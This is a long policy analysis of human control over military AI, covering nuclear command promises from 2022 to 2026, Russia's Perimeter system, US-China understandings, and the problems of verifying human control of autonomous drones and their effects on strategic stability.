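Early-warning satellites look for the heat of a missile launch, and radars track the missiles later in flight. AI could tell a launch from a fire or a reflection faster than an analyst can. But in September 1983, a Soviet warning system with simpler software mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. He drew on knowledge of how a war might begin, which a program trained only on satellite data would not have.

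Nuclear attacks are so unlikely that even excellent warning software would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the software catches every attack and raises a false alarm on only one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, ten of every eleven alarms will be false. Developers would also struggle to measure the software's error rate because nobody has ever launched a nuclear missile attack, so they would have to rely on simulations.

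At the assessment stage, officers compare reports and judge whether an attack is under way, who launched it and how large it is. American officers look for confirmation from two kinds of sensor, satellites and radar. If one AI model processed the data from both, a single flaw could produce the same error in both sets of results.

The leader then receives a summary and a set of options. A missile from another continent takes about 30 minutes to arrive and one from a nearby submarine can take much less, so he may have only a few minutes to choose. AI could predict the enemy's next move, estimate deaths or rank the options. He would still make the choice, but he would have little time to question the software's output. Israeli officers described the same difficulty with Lavender, though for far smaller decisions.

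Once a leader has decided to launch nuclear weapons, the command system has to prove that the order is genuine and get it to the crews, even through damaged or jammed links. AI could pick the routes or spot forged messages. A government could also automate the launch itself, to save time or because it doubts that crews would obey, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile once it has been launched.

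A promise that humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons covers only the leader's choice. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would improve leaders' decisions but must never make them. The United States therefore intends to use AI in the steps around the decision, and most of the risk in the examples above comes from those steps.

### The promises of 2022 and 2024

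The United States, Britain and France made the broadest promise in a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" covers warning, assessment and advice, and "executing" covers sending orders and launching the weapons. The promise is weakened by the word "critical", because each government decides which actions qualify. A government might not count discarding satellite images before an officer sees them as critical, even if a program doing this discards an important one.

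The first version of the American Political Declaration on military AI, from February 2023, contained the same commitment. The version that other governments endorsed from November 2023 onward omitted it, so endorsing the declaration did not commit them to anything on nuclear command. Congress wrote part of the idea into American law in December 2024, making it policy that AI should not weaken the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's nuclear orders.

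China made its promise on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima. Both governments reported that the two presidents had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". American officials had spent months asking China and Russia for such a statement.

The Lima sentence is narrower than the 2022 promise because it mentions only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not "informing" that decision. China could therefore let AI judge whether an attack was under way and recommend a response without violating the Lima sentence. Officials had little chance to settle such details. The two countries last held nuclear arms control talks in November 2023, and China refused to continue them because of American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

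### Russia and the Perimeter system

Russia has joined neither promise. Its published nuclear doctrine, which Putin last revised in November 2024, says that the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. On that decision, Russia's written policy is close to the Lima sentence, but Russia can change the policy on its own, and other governments cannot invoke it as a commitment.

Perimeter is the main reason people doubt that a Russian leader would always make the decision. The Soviet Union built the system, often called the Dead Hand, to make sure it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. It entered service in 1985. The fullest account for general readers is David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), which draws on interviews with people who worked on it. In that account, retaliation required several things to happen in order:

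1. The leadership switched the system on in a crisis.
2. Sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. The system lost contact with the leadership.
4. A small crew of officers in a deep bunker then decided whether to fire command rockets, which would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

Soviet designers considered a version without the crew, but Hoffman reports that the leadership rejected it. By his account, then, the system could not launch a nuclear strike by itself, contrary to its popular image. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter still existed and was on duty. No reliable public evidence shows whether Russia has kept the crew or whether the system now uses AI.

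Perimeter also shows how a promise about "the decision" can fail without anyone openly breaking it. The officers in the bunker are human, so the Lima wording allows them to make the choice instead of the president. If Russia replaced them with software, it could still argue that the president had decided in advance, when he switched the system on. The 2022 wording would be harder to get around, because firing the command rockets is surely critical to executing a decision.

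### The General Assembly resolution of 2025

In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a Mexican-led resolution demanding "human control and oversight" of nuclear command systems, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. Mexico's foreign ministry said that advanced AI could bring programming mistakes, cyber failures or autonomous behaviour into the management of nuclear weapons, according to OKDIARIO's *Mexico achieves an unprecedented victory at the UN* (2026).

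Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against the resolution: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The other three opponents were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, the United Nations reported. China, India and Pakistan did not vote against it. Four of the six nuclear-armed opponents are democracies and two are autocracies, so possessing nuclear weapons predicts opposition much better than regime type does. The resolution also had far less support than the one on LAWS, on which only seven states abstained that day. Some of the 44 states that abstained on the nuclear resolution probably did so because they rely on an ally's nuclear weapons.

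Britain, France and the United States had promised human control themselves, so they are very unlikely to have objected to the principle. The resolution's wording suggests other reasons. It covers whole systems of command, control and communications, while the 2022 promise covers only critical actions. It also demands human control, and does so "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", which ties a safety measure to disarmament. A nuclear power might also refuse on principle to let the Assembly set standards for its most secret equipment. The United States had objected to international management of military AI in the same session, and that objection applies well to this resolution. Russia generally holds that states need no new standard of human control, which would explain its vote too.

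| Step | US, Britain and France, 2022 | Biden and Xi, 2024 | General Assembly, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning and assessment | Covered if "critical" | Open | Covered where part of a command system |
| Advice to the leader | Covered if "critical" | Open | Covered where part of a command system |
| Decision to use nuclear weapons | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Sending the order | Covered if "critical" | Open | Covered |
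| Launch | Covered if "critical" | Open | Covered |

The last column looks strongest, but the resolution does not bind anyone and most nuclear-armed states rejected it.

In October 2026, India's representative told the UN that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" and that humans should take the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). That position is as narrow as the Lima sentence. India also repeated its call for de-alerting, keeping weapons at a lower state of readiness so that nobody can launch them within minutes. De-alerting could do more for human control than another promise would, because a leader with hours to decide can have people check the software's output.

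At a review conference of the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, 75 states without such weapons urged the nuclear powers to keep their arsenals entirely under human control, the Indian outlet ETV Bharat reported in December 2026. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended.

### The September agreements

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. The two governments agreed to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

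CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reported that the White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The White House also said that both leaders had agreed on the term, but the Chinese text calls the talks the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The difference is mostly branding, but it is a poor sign for two governments that still have to agree on definitions.

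Neither the channel nor the memorandum is specifically about nuclear weapons. The memorandum is between the two militaries and would presumably apply to a collision at sea or a drone malfunction. The Chinese text does not define an "AI incident". The phrase could mean a military system that fired by mistake, a civilian model that escaped its developers' control, or a cyberattack by criminals who used AI. Each side would need different people on the line for each of these, but the text does not name an office, set a deadline for reporting or require either side to answer.

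The choice matters because the governments may want the channel for different purposes. Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, said the leaders had agreed to make good use of the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, has since blamed Chinese models for AI-based attacks. The governments could easily end up using a channel meant for incidents to make accusations, and each would then hesitate to admit a fault through it.

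Trump also limited what the dialogue could cover. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he told reporters that America would not slow down and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China because America was ahead. Officials could still agree on which steps in nuclear command need a person, since that reveals little about the technology, but they would find it much harder to discuss why a warning system had failed.

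### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Bessent described the November meeting in a CNBC interview the next day, which The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and later that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

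The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports no agreement on military decisions. It says Xi called for the two countries to communicate and coordinate more to guard against the safety risks of AI and make sure it "always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's own view. His words cover all AI, both civilian and military, and resemble the phrase "always under human control" in China's 2022 paper on LAWS, which leaves each country to choose its own measures.

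The two accounts do not contradict each other, since a readout can leave out something the leaders agreed. Bessent was in a position to know, because he sat beside Trump at the start of the talks, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Trump announced some "joint guardrails" at the White House on 20 November, the day of Bessent's interview, Frudd (2026) reported in *Bessent* for The Epoch Times. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, so the two countries would have no text to consult if they later disagreed about what they had promised. The only detailed account comes from one side, from Bessent, who has no authority over the armed forces.

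Bessent's wording also leaves much undecided. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, as TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* noted.

| Bessent's words | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| "any military decisions" | Whether this includes routine ones, such as a ship's gun firing at a missile |
| "involved" | Whether a person must approve the action, may simply watch, or need only have planned it |
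| "autonomous" | Whether this includes a weapon that a person launches and can recall |
| "major" | Whether the number of weapons, the target or the danger of a wider war makes an action major |
| "launched" | Whether anyone must approve the strikes that follow the start of an operation |

The first two quotations also differ in scope, because one covers *any* decision and the other only *major* actions. If only major actions count, a president who orders a campaign has met the requirement, and autonomous weapons may then pick every target in it. If every decision counts, a person must take part in each one, but launching a munition that searches for its own targets might qualify as taking part. Either way, the United States could probably keep Directive 3000.09 unchanged, and China could keep the weapons it calls acceptable.

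The Shenzhen understanding covers major military actions, which by any definition include a nuclear strike. For nuclear weapons, it repeats the Lima promise in weaker terms, because it calls for human involvement rather than human control. Unlike the Lima promise, it also covers conventional war, where the armed forces are much closer to using AI without a person's approval.

### The three-way statement

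Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen later that day. The three announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". According to the Arms Control Association, the statement set out no steps for limiting arsenals or managing risks, and its other main points concerned UN reform, petroleum products and the International Criminal Court. The summary in City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration* contains nothing on AI either. Russia thus left Shenzhen without a public commitment like China's, although all three leaders were there and could have reused the Lima sentence.

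The new dialogue fills a gap. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 (AP, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026), and Washington had ended its strategic stability talks with Moscow after the invasion of Ukraine. Human control of nuclear decisions would be one of the easier subjects for the three countries to start with. Limits on warheads are harder to agree on, because China has a little over 600 warheads and the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each.

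### Useful first steps or free promises?

Critics can fairly say that the nuclear promises changed nothing. No president wants a machine to make a decision as important as whether to use nuclear weapons, and an autocrat who guards his authority has even less reason to allow it. The three Western powers described their 2022 promise as long-standing policy, Russia's doctrine already reserves the decision for the president, and China's military values central control. A government gives up nothing by promising not to do what it never intended to do, so the promise is not evidence of restraint.

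That criticism is weaker for conventional weapons. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine of April 2026 raises the possibility that American forces may have to adopt completely autonomous systems, so at least one side has considered going further than a strict reading of Bessent's words would allow. Defining "major" and "involved" would therefore limit what that side could do, which may be one reason the terms remain undefined.

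Supporters of such understandings say they can lead to further steps, such as military talks and crisis mechanisms. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told CBS News that these could make stability between the two countries more durable than the leaders' personal diplomacy could. A president's public promise also gives officials something to cite against a later proposal to automate a step. That could matter if missiles become faster and warning times shorter, because a government that doesn't want to delegate today might then be tempted to.

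Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions humans must make. He also said there are still few concrete scenarios for how an AI error could start or prolong a war. American and Chinese officials could write such scenarios together without disclosing any equipment, and would quickly find out whether they mean the same thing by "involved".

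The history of the sentence "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" supports both sides. When Reagan and Gorbachev first endorsed it in 1985, their governments were already negotiating arms reductions, and two years later the two leaders signed a treaty eliminating a class of missiles. Five nuclear powers endorsed it again in January 2022, with no comparable negotiations under way, and Russia invaded Ukraine the following month. Because the wording was the same both times, it explains little of what followed.

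The September agreements are more promising by that standard than the Shenzhen understanding, although they attracted less notice. An incident channel needs staff and a procedure, and a military memorandum needs a text that both sides sign. Each government can see whether the other has these in place, but neither can easily see whether a person took part in a decision. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, told AP that the three-way meeting could at best begin a process leading to sustained talks on reducing arsenals. No such talks supported the Lima sentence, and its wording was no more precise two years later.

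## Why human control is hard to verify

The same drone can attack a target chosen by a pilot or by its own software, and an observer usually cannot tell which. Verification normally depends on counting or measuring something, such as missiles in silos or uranium in a plant, but a person's part in a decision cannot be counted or measured in this way.

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, considered a drone that already finds, tracks and ranks targets but waits for a person to approve an attack. A software switch could be enough to make it autonomous, so an army could declare it as piloted and keep the autonomous mode ready for war. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) points out that even if armies let inspectors read the software, the owner could upload a different version soon after the inspectors left.

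A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be much easier to check than human control, because bomb bays, guns and attachment points under the wings are visible. But Altmann counts about 40 countries that own armed drones, and he does not expect them to give the drones up soon.

A rule also has to be clear before anyone can verify it. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) think that states could prohibit some military uses of AI if everyone knew which uses the ban covered and could check compliance. Gubrud and Altmann's proposed treaty is clear because it would require a person to select every target and start every attack. The phrase "control and human judgment" in the Geneva text is vague. Even with perfect records, inspectors could establish only that a commander let a munition search an area for 30 minutes, not whether that was enough control. The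 Trump–Xi understanding has the same problem because it doesn't define "involved".

### What an inspector could observe

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Weapons, sensors, and chips suited to AI | Whether the software uses them to choose targets |
| Communication links | That an operator could have been in contact | Whether he chose the target |
| Logs | Who gave which command, and when | Whether the logs are genuine and complete |
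| Exercises and tests | That a weapon can attack by itself, if inspectors see it do so | Whether a weapon that waits for orders has another mode |
| Training | How many operators there are, and what they practise | What they do in war |
| Conduct in war | Reactions too fast for a person, or more attacks at once than the operators could manage | Who chose the target in a slower, single attack |

Most of this evidence is better at showing autonomy than human control, and it can mislead even about autonomy. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* notes that autonomous weapons can work without a constant link to an operator. A drone that hits a moving truck under heavy jamming therefore probably used software to steer. But the pilot may have picked that truck before losing contact, in which case the weapon would not count as a LAWS under the Chair's reading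 of the Geneva definition. A lack of radio signals is also weak evidence of autonomy, because pilots control some drones through a trailing fibre-optic cable.

Altmann suggests looking for swarms that split into more independent groups than any realistic number of operators could direct. An army could avoid suspicion by attacking more slowly and with fewer drones at a time, but it would then lose much of the speed that Altmann considers the main military reason for wanting autonomous weapons.

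Gubrud and Altmann also expected tests to expose a cheating state, since powerful autonomous weapons need long trials in autonomous mode and a large programme is difficult to hide. In a later paper, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, they proposed routine inspections of sites where states develop, test, make and store remotely operated weapons. The argument about tests has since weakened, because armies now openly develop software that recognises vehicles and guides a piloted drone over its last few hundred metres, and much of that work would apply equally well to an autonomous drone.

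### Why governments refuse inspections

A state can prove its compliance by letting inspectors in, so fear of cheating alone cannot explain why arms control so often fails. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the obstacle is what else the inspectors would see. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Other governments were never sure that the programmes had ended, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

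In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may arm in secret and another tries to notice. An agreement has to be transparent enough to deter cheating. Leaving out the discount for later payoffs, their condition is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Here τ is the chance that the monitoring state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds in a given period. *G* is how much better off the cheater is if it succeeds than if it is caught, and *k* is the cost of trying. *S* is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance. The cheater loses that reward if it is caught or if it succeeds, because success becomes visible.

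Suppose that *S* is 10, *G* is 20 and *k* is 1. If an attempt has a 20 per cent chance of success, detection only has to work 12.5 per cent of the time. If the chance of success is 50 per cent, detection has to work 80 per cent of the time, or 100 per cent if trying also costs nothing. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why software is a hard case. Building a secret missile takes years and a great deal of money, whereas an army can quickly and cheaply switch on an autonomous mode in drones it already owns.

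There is also a limit to how open a state can safely be, because openness gives the monitoring state information it could use in a war. Past some point, the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting that information than by keeping the agreement. No agreement is possible if deterring cheating requires more openness than is safe.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies to find out what worsens the conflict between monitoring an agreement and protecting secrets. One factor is how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses, which determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. The other is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how many other secrets an inspector might learn. Agreements nearly always fail when military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish and the technology is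 widely used. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" and place drones in it from 2006 onwards.

A technology can become easier to control, as long-range rockets did. An American–Soviet freeze on missiles failed in 1964 largely because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States wanted extensive inspections, which the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and looked different from space rockets, so the two countries could agree on limits without inspections.

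A rule on human control is even harder to verify, because inspectors must distinguish two versions of the same military drone, one that needs a person's order to attack and one that doesn't. Inspection also puts unusually valuable secrets at risk. For example, an enemy who learned from the software how a drone recognises a truck could work out how to disguise one. Proposals for verifying human control therefore try to produce evidence that a person gave the order while revealing as little as possible about the weapon.

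### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking attacks afterwards. The control station would record what the operator saw, the operator's commands, a video of his hands on the controls, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. The state would keep this record. A computer would also turn it into a hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters any part of the record and that nobody can use to reconstruct it.

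A sealed box with a publicly known design would store the time of the command and a hash, a code computed from the record of the attack. A second box on the weapon would record when the weapon fired, and would receive the hash from the control station as evidence that the weapon and the station were in contact. Inspectors from a treaty organisation would collect the hashes during visits. Months later, when the information no longer mattered to the fighting, they could request the full record of a particular attack and check that it produced the same hash.

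Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible, because armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks. The code also makes forgery difficult, since a false record would have to be ready at the moment of the attack. But it proves only that nobody has changed the record since then, so video staged beforehand would pass. An army could also use weapons it had never registered, which would leave no codes.

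An operator who approves whatever the software proposes would still produce a genuine record of approvals. That record would at least show how long the operator looked at each target, which is the information missing from the dispute over Israel's Lavender system.

No army is known to have tried the scheme. In 2024 Altmann was still calling for simulations, hardware tests and a systematic study of ways to cheat. He also wanted more work on weapons that destroy themselves when they strike, because they would have to send their data to the control station just before impact. Many of the drones in Ukraine work this way, and jamming often cuts their link at that moment.

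The delay is a further weakness. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, quotes the former American official Paul Nitze's test that verification should detect a militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond. A record that arrives months after an attack may come too late for a response, and in peacetime there are no attacks to record. The scheme would be more useful for holding people to account after a war than for preventing a surprise at the start of one.

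### What a random check can find

Suppose an army carries out 10,000 drone attacks and 200 of them (2 per cent) break the rule. Inspectors choose 100 records at random. Each record has a 98 per cent chance of showing a lawful attack, so the chance that all 100 do is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. The inspectors therefore have about an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one breach. Checking 149 records would raise that chance above 95 per cent.

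That is impressive for a sample of one attack in a hundred, but it depends on honest records.

| What the army does about the 200 breaches | Chance that 100 records expose at least one |
|---|---|
| Hands over honest records | 87% |
| Forges all 200, and inspectors recognise one forgery in ten | 18% |
| Forges all 200 perfectly | 0% |
| Uses unregistered weapons, so the attacks are not on the list | 0% |

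A larger sample doesn't help in the last two cases. Inspectors could read every record on the list and still find nothing.

An army could also admit that some records are missing and blame the war. If fighting had destroyed 5 per cent of them, a sample of 100 would include about five missing records. If the army then also destroyed the records of its 200 breaches, the sample would include about seven. Chance alone often produces a difference of that size, so the inspectors could not accuse anyone on that basis.

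Inspectors would do better to start from the battlefield, by picking, say, 100 wrecked drones or strike sites and asking for the matching records. An unregistered weapon would then show up as an attack without a code. Altmann's scheme allows for such challenges, and for evidence from witnesses and the internet. But inspectors would need access to the sites and proof of whose drone it was, and an enemy might plant wreckage.

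Even with honest records, the method is likely to miss rare breaches. If one attack in 1,000 broke the rule, checking 100 records would find a breach only about 10 per cent of the time.

### Inspecting chips and software

Mittelsteadt, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, looked for ways to inspect a drone without reading all of its software. He would divide the system into parts. Some, such as the operating system, would stay closed to inspectors, who would assume they contain AI. The part that releases weapons would be open, and inspectors would trace every path by which an order to fire could reach it. A small program at the entrance to this part could accept target coordinates from the closed parts but reject any order to fire that didn't come from a person.

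The method would reduce what a state has to reveal, but existing drones are not built this way, and the separation might slow them down or expose them to hackers. The design would also let AI choose the coordinates while a person pressed the button, which would satisfy the inspectors but give that person little control.

A cruder check is to look for chips designed for AI. Mittelsteadt recommends it only as a first step, because ordinary processors can also run AI and may be fast enough for a small drone. Many everyday chips now include AI circuits, so finding them in a drone proves less than it did in 2021.

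Inspectors could keep a hash of the approved software and check the drone's software against it at the next visit. This would catch a secret autonomous mode that the army installed between visits and left in place, but not one it removed before the inspectors returned. Every legitimate update would also change the hash, and an army at war may update its drones every month. Mittelsteadt also suggests a sensor that learns the normal pattern of electromagnetic radiation from a drone's circuits and reports any change. In one study, a similar technique detected malicious software more than 99 per cent of the time, but ageing parts, radar and power lines could all disturb such a sensor in the field. Mittelsteadt presents all these mechanisms as ideas for engineers to investigate.

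Even full access to the software might not be enough to verify human control. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI with older arms control, in which experts could independently confirm physical measurements. Researchers are learning to interpret neural networks, but their methods do not yet produce conclusions that all experts would accept.

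*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that secure chips could enforce commitments about how a military drone makes decisions, instead of only reporting breaches. A state could evade this by fitting different chips, so inspectors would still have to examine the drones. The paper calls the idea "still quite speculative" and leaves open whether anyone can translate arms control commitments into rules that a chip can check. A chip might be able to check a requirement to fire only after a signed command, but not a requirement to exercise appropriate judgment.

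### What nuclear inspections can teach

Nuclear arms control has the best record of any field with inspections. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failure in the strongest systems, which cover the spread of nuclear weapons, American and Russian arsenals, and nuclear tests. Weaker earlier systems did fail. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections, because inspectors concentrated on the facilities it had declared. An army that kept drones unregistered would exploit the same weakness.

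Baker applies these lessons to the training of large AI models on thousands of specialised chips. Inspectors would visit data centres and use mechanisms built into the chips to check how a developer had trained a model. One possible rule would require particular safety training for large models used in autonomous weapons. But software that recognises vehicles from a small drone needs far less computing power, so a state could train it outside the monitored data centres. The chip mechanisms also still need development, unlike the nuclear methods, which have been used for decades.

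His most useful lesson for autonomous weapons is that every strong nuclear verification system grew out of a weaker one. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones. States could similarly begin by exchanging photographs and basic data on their armed drones, as European states already do for tanks and other major weapons.

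Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, is more pessimistic about technology. He imagines an agreement by the United States and China to declare and monitor every AI training run above a certain size. A developer could evade it by splitting a run between companies, or by finding a more efficient method that stays below the limit. Better analysis would help inspectors detect such evasion, but it would also help them extract secrets from the data they receive. States would then release less data, which would increase doubt about compliance and lead to more demands for access.

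Daley wants the inspected state to be able to check what inspectors collected and kept, but he concedes that nobody has shown this would work against a hostile government. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group, doubts that tools from the AI industry will protect secrets as well as states demand in arms control.

In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. The dispute could not be settled scientifically, because each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Governments that adopted sealed attack records would have a similar argument over how many missing records to tolerate.

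### Do closed political systems make it harder?

Coe and Vaynman's theory implies that China and Russia would risk more than a Western state by accepting identical inspections. Where the press is free and civilian companies run the sites that inspectors visit, foreigners already know much of what an inspection would reveal. In a closed state, the same visit might expose corruption, dissent in the army or a weak economy.

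Openness also allows some monitoring without a treaty. Outsiders know about the use of Lavender, the cuts to the Pentagon's test office and the errors behind the Minab strike largely through leaks and audits. American courts can order the government to release documents, although they often defer to claims of military secrecy. Russia is much less open, but videos on Russian channels gave UN investigators evidence about the Kherson attacks.

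Leaks are a poor substitute for verification. They usually follow a disaster, and reporters are unlikely to learn that an operator approved an uneventful strike without reviewing it. China also cannot treat an absence of leaks as proof that American forces are complying.

Democracies have also refused inspections. Coe and Vaynman report that Britain resisted them between the world wars because they might have revealed its military weaknesses. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections under a ban on anti-satellite weapons could "create an unacceptable risk" by disclosing information, according to Vaynman and Volpe. The Pentagon removed its weapons test reports in 2026 out of the same concern.

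Some American critics fear an agreement would bind the open side more tightly. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that Washington is reluctant to act on violations and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles partly supports this, since the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking it in 2014 but did not leave until 2019. Baker's broader review is more positive, since most observers think both countries largely complied with their nuclear arms treaties.

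Closed states sometimes let inspectors in. The Soviet Union accepted them in the 1987 missile treaty, while Gorbachev was loosening political control at home. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), as New Books Network summarises it, argues that uncertainty caused by domestic change, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible. Russia was already authoritarian when it agreed to inspections under New START in 2010. It suspended its part in the treaty's transparency measures in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. By then, Russia's relations with the United States had collapsed, though it had the same type of government as in 2010.

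Regime type therefore affects the drawbacks of inspections more than whether they happen. For autonomous weapons, the technology is probably a greater obstacle than regime type, because two democracies that distrusted each other still could not tell a piloted drone from an autonomous one.

### Rules that work without verification

States generally respect some weapons bans that have no means of verification. Gubrud and Altmann cite the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets, weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays, and lasers designed to blind. Armies can achieve what these weapons do in other ways, so they give up little by complying.

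Autonomous drones can keep attacking when jamming stops piloted ones. The think tank CNAS (2022) notes that states have held back from using certain weapons even in total war. But it also cites the legal scholar Sean Watts, who found that weapons offering unprecedented access to enemy targets have tended to be hard to regulate. An unverified rule is thus more likely to work for weapons that commanders don't want anyway, such as those that nobody can stop once activated, than for a drone that reliably finds tanks under jamming.

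The bans on landmines and cluster munitions rely on national reports and on monitoring by independent organisations. These methods suit weapons that are easy to recognise. Because autonomous drones are not easy to recognise, Gubrud and Altmann would also require national laws that punish violations and oblige soldiers to report them. Soldiers could then help monitor compliance, but mainly in countries where they can report their superiors safely.

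Governments could start by keeping records voluntarily. Altmann suggests that, even without a treaty, a trusted intermediary could hold the codes and confirm that a recording is authentic, so that a government could answer a false accusation. Russia, for example, might have used such a recording to dispute the report of its autonomous attack on civilians in July 2026. But a recording that proved a pilot had chosen those targets could also be evidence of a war crime, so an army might prefer to leave that unproven.

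## Effects on strategic stability

An army that cannot tell whether a rival's drones need human approval to attack has to prepare for the possibility that they don't. Those preparations can make a crisis more dangerous even when neither government wants a war.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) argues that autonomous weapons threaten both arms race stability and crisis stability. It predicts an arms race because the software is easy to copy and civilian industry already makes many of the components. It also predicts that states will have stronger reasons to strike first in a crisis, because swarms are cheap, put no soldiers at risk and are hard to defend against. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) is less certain. It finds logical arguments on both sides and considers AI too new in nuclear forces to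 support even a weak empirical claim about its effects. Most of the evidence therefore comes from reasoning, analogies and games.

### Pressure to automate before a rival does

The radio link to a remotely piloted drone can delay its response by a few seconds, and the operator's decision can add a few minutes. An autonomous drone avoids both delays, so a government that insists on human approval may fear losing to one that doesn't.

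In 2016, Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said that the United States would delegate lethal authority to machines only where events move faster than human reactions, as in cyber or electronic warfare. But he also warned, in a remark quoted by Altmann and Sauer, that a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" might force the United States to reconsider. The Pentagon's 2026 targeting doctrine contains a similar argument. In its 2021 position paper on military AI, China asked major powers not to seek absolute military advantage and warned of miscalculation and escalation.

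The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* relays Horowitz's point that fighting at machine speed can help a country win a war faster but can also make it lose faster. A leader who expects to lose a conventional war within hours may let commanders launch nuclear weapons without further orders, or plan to launch as soon as sensors report an attack.

Horowitz thinks the danger depends mainly on how confident a state is that it could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. AI could weaken that confidence by helping drones follow mobile missile launchers, or by helping sensors in narrow seas detect submarines. He doubts that either would work well enough for a disarming strike, because a launcher can move between the sighting and the strike, and tracking submarines would take very many sensors with better batteries than exist now. But a government may react to the fear of such a strike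 long before anyone can carry one out. Russia was reportedly alarmed when Americans discussed using stealthy drones for missile defence. In 2018 Putin described an uncrewed underwater vehicle, later named Poseidon, that would carry a nuclear weapon, although analysts disagree about how close it is to deployment.

### An illustration with two players

Suppose two rival states each decide whether to keep human approval or automate, without knowing the other's choice. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for the first state, and the second state's payoffs mirror them.

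| | Rival keeps approval | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| First state keeps approval | 3 | 0 |
| First state automates | 2 | 1 |

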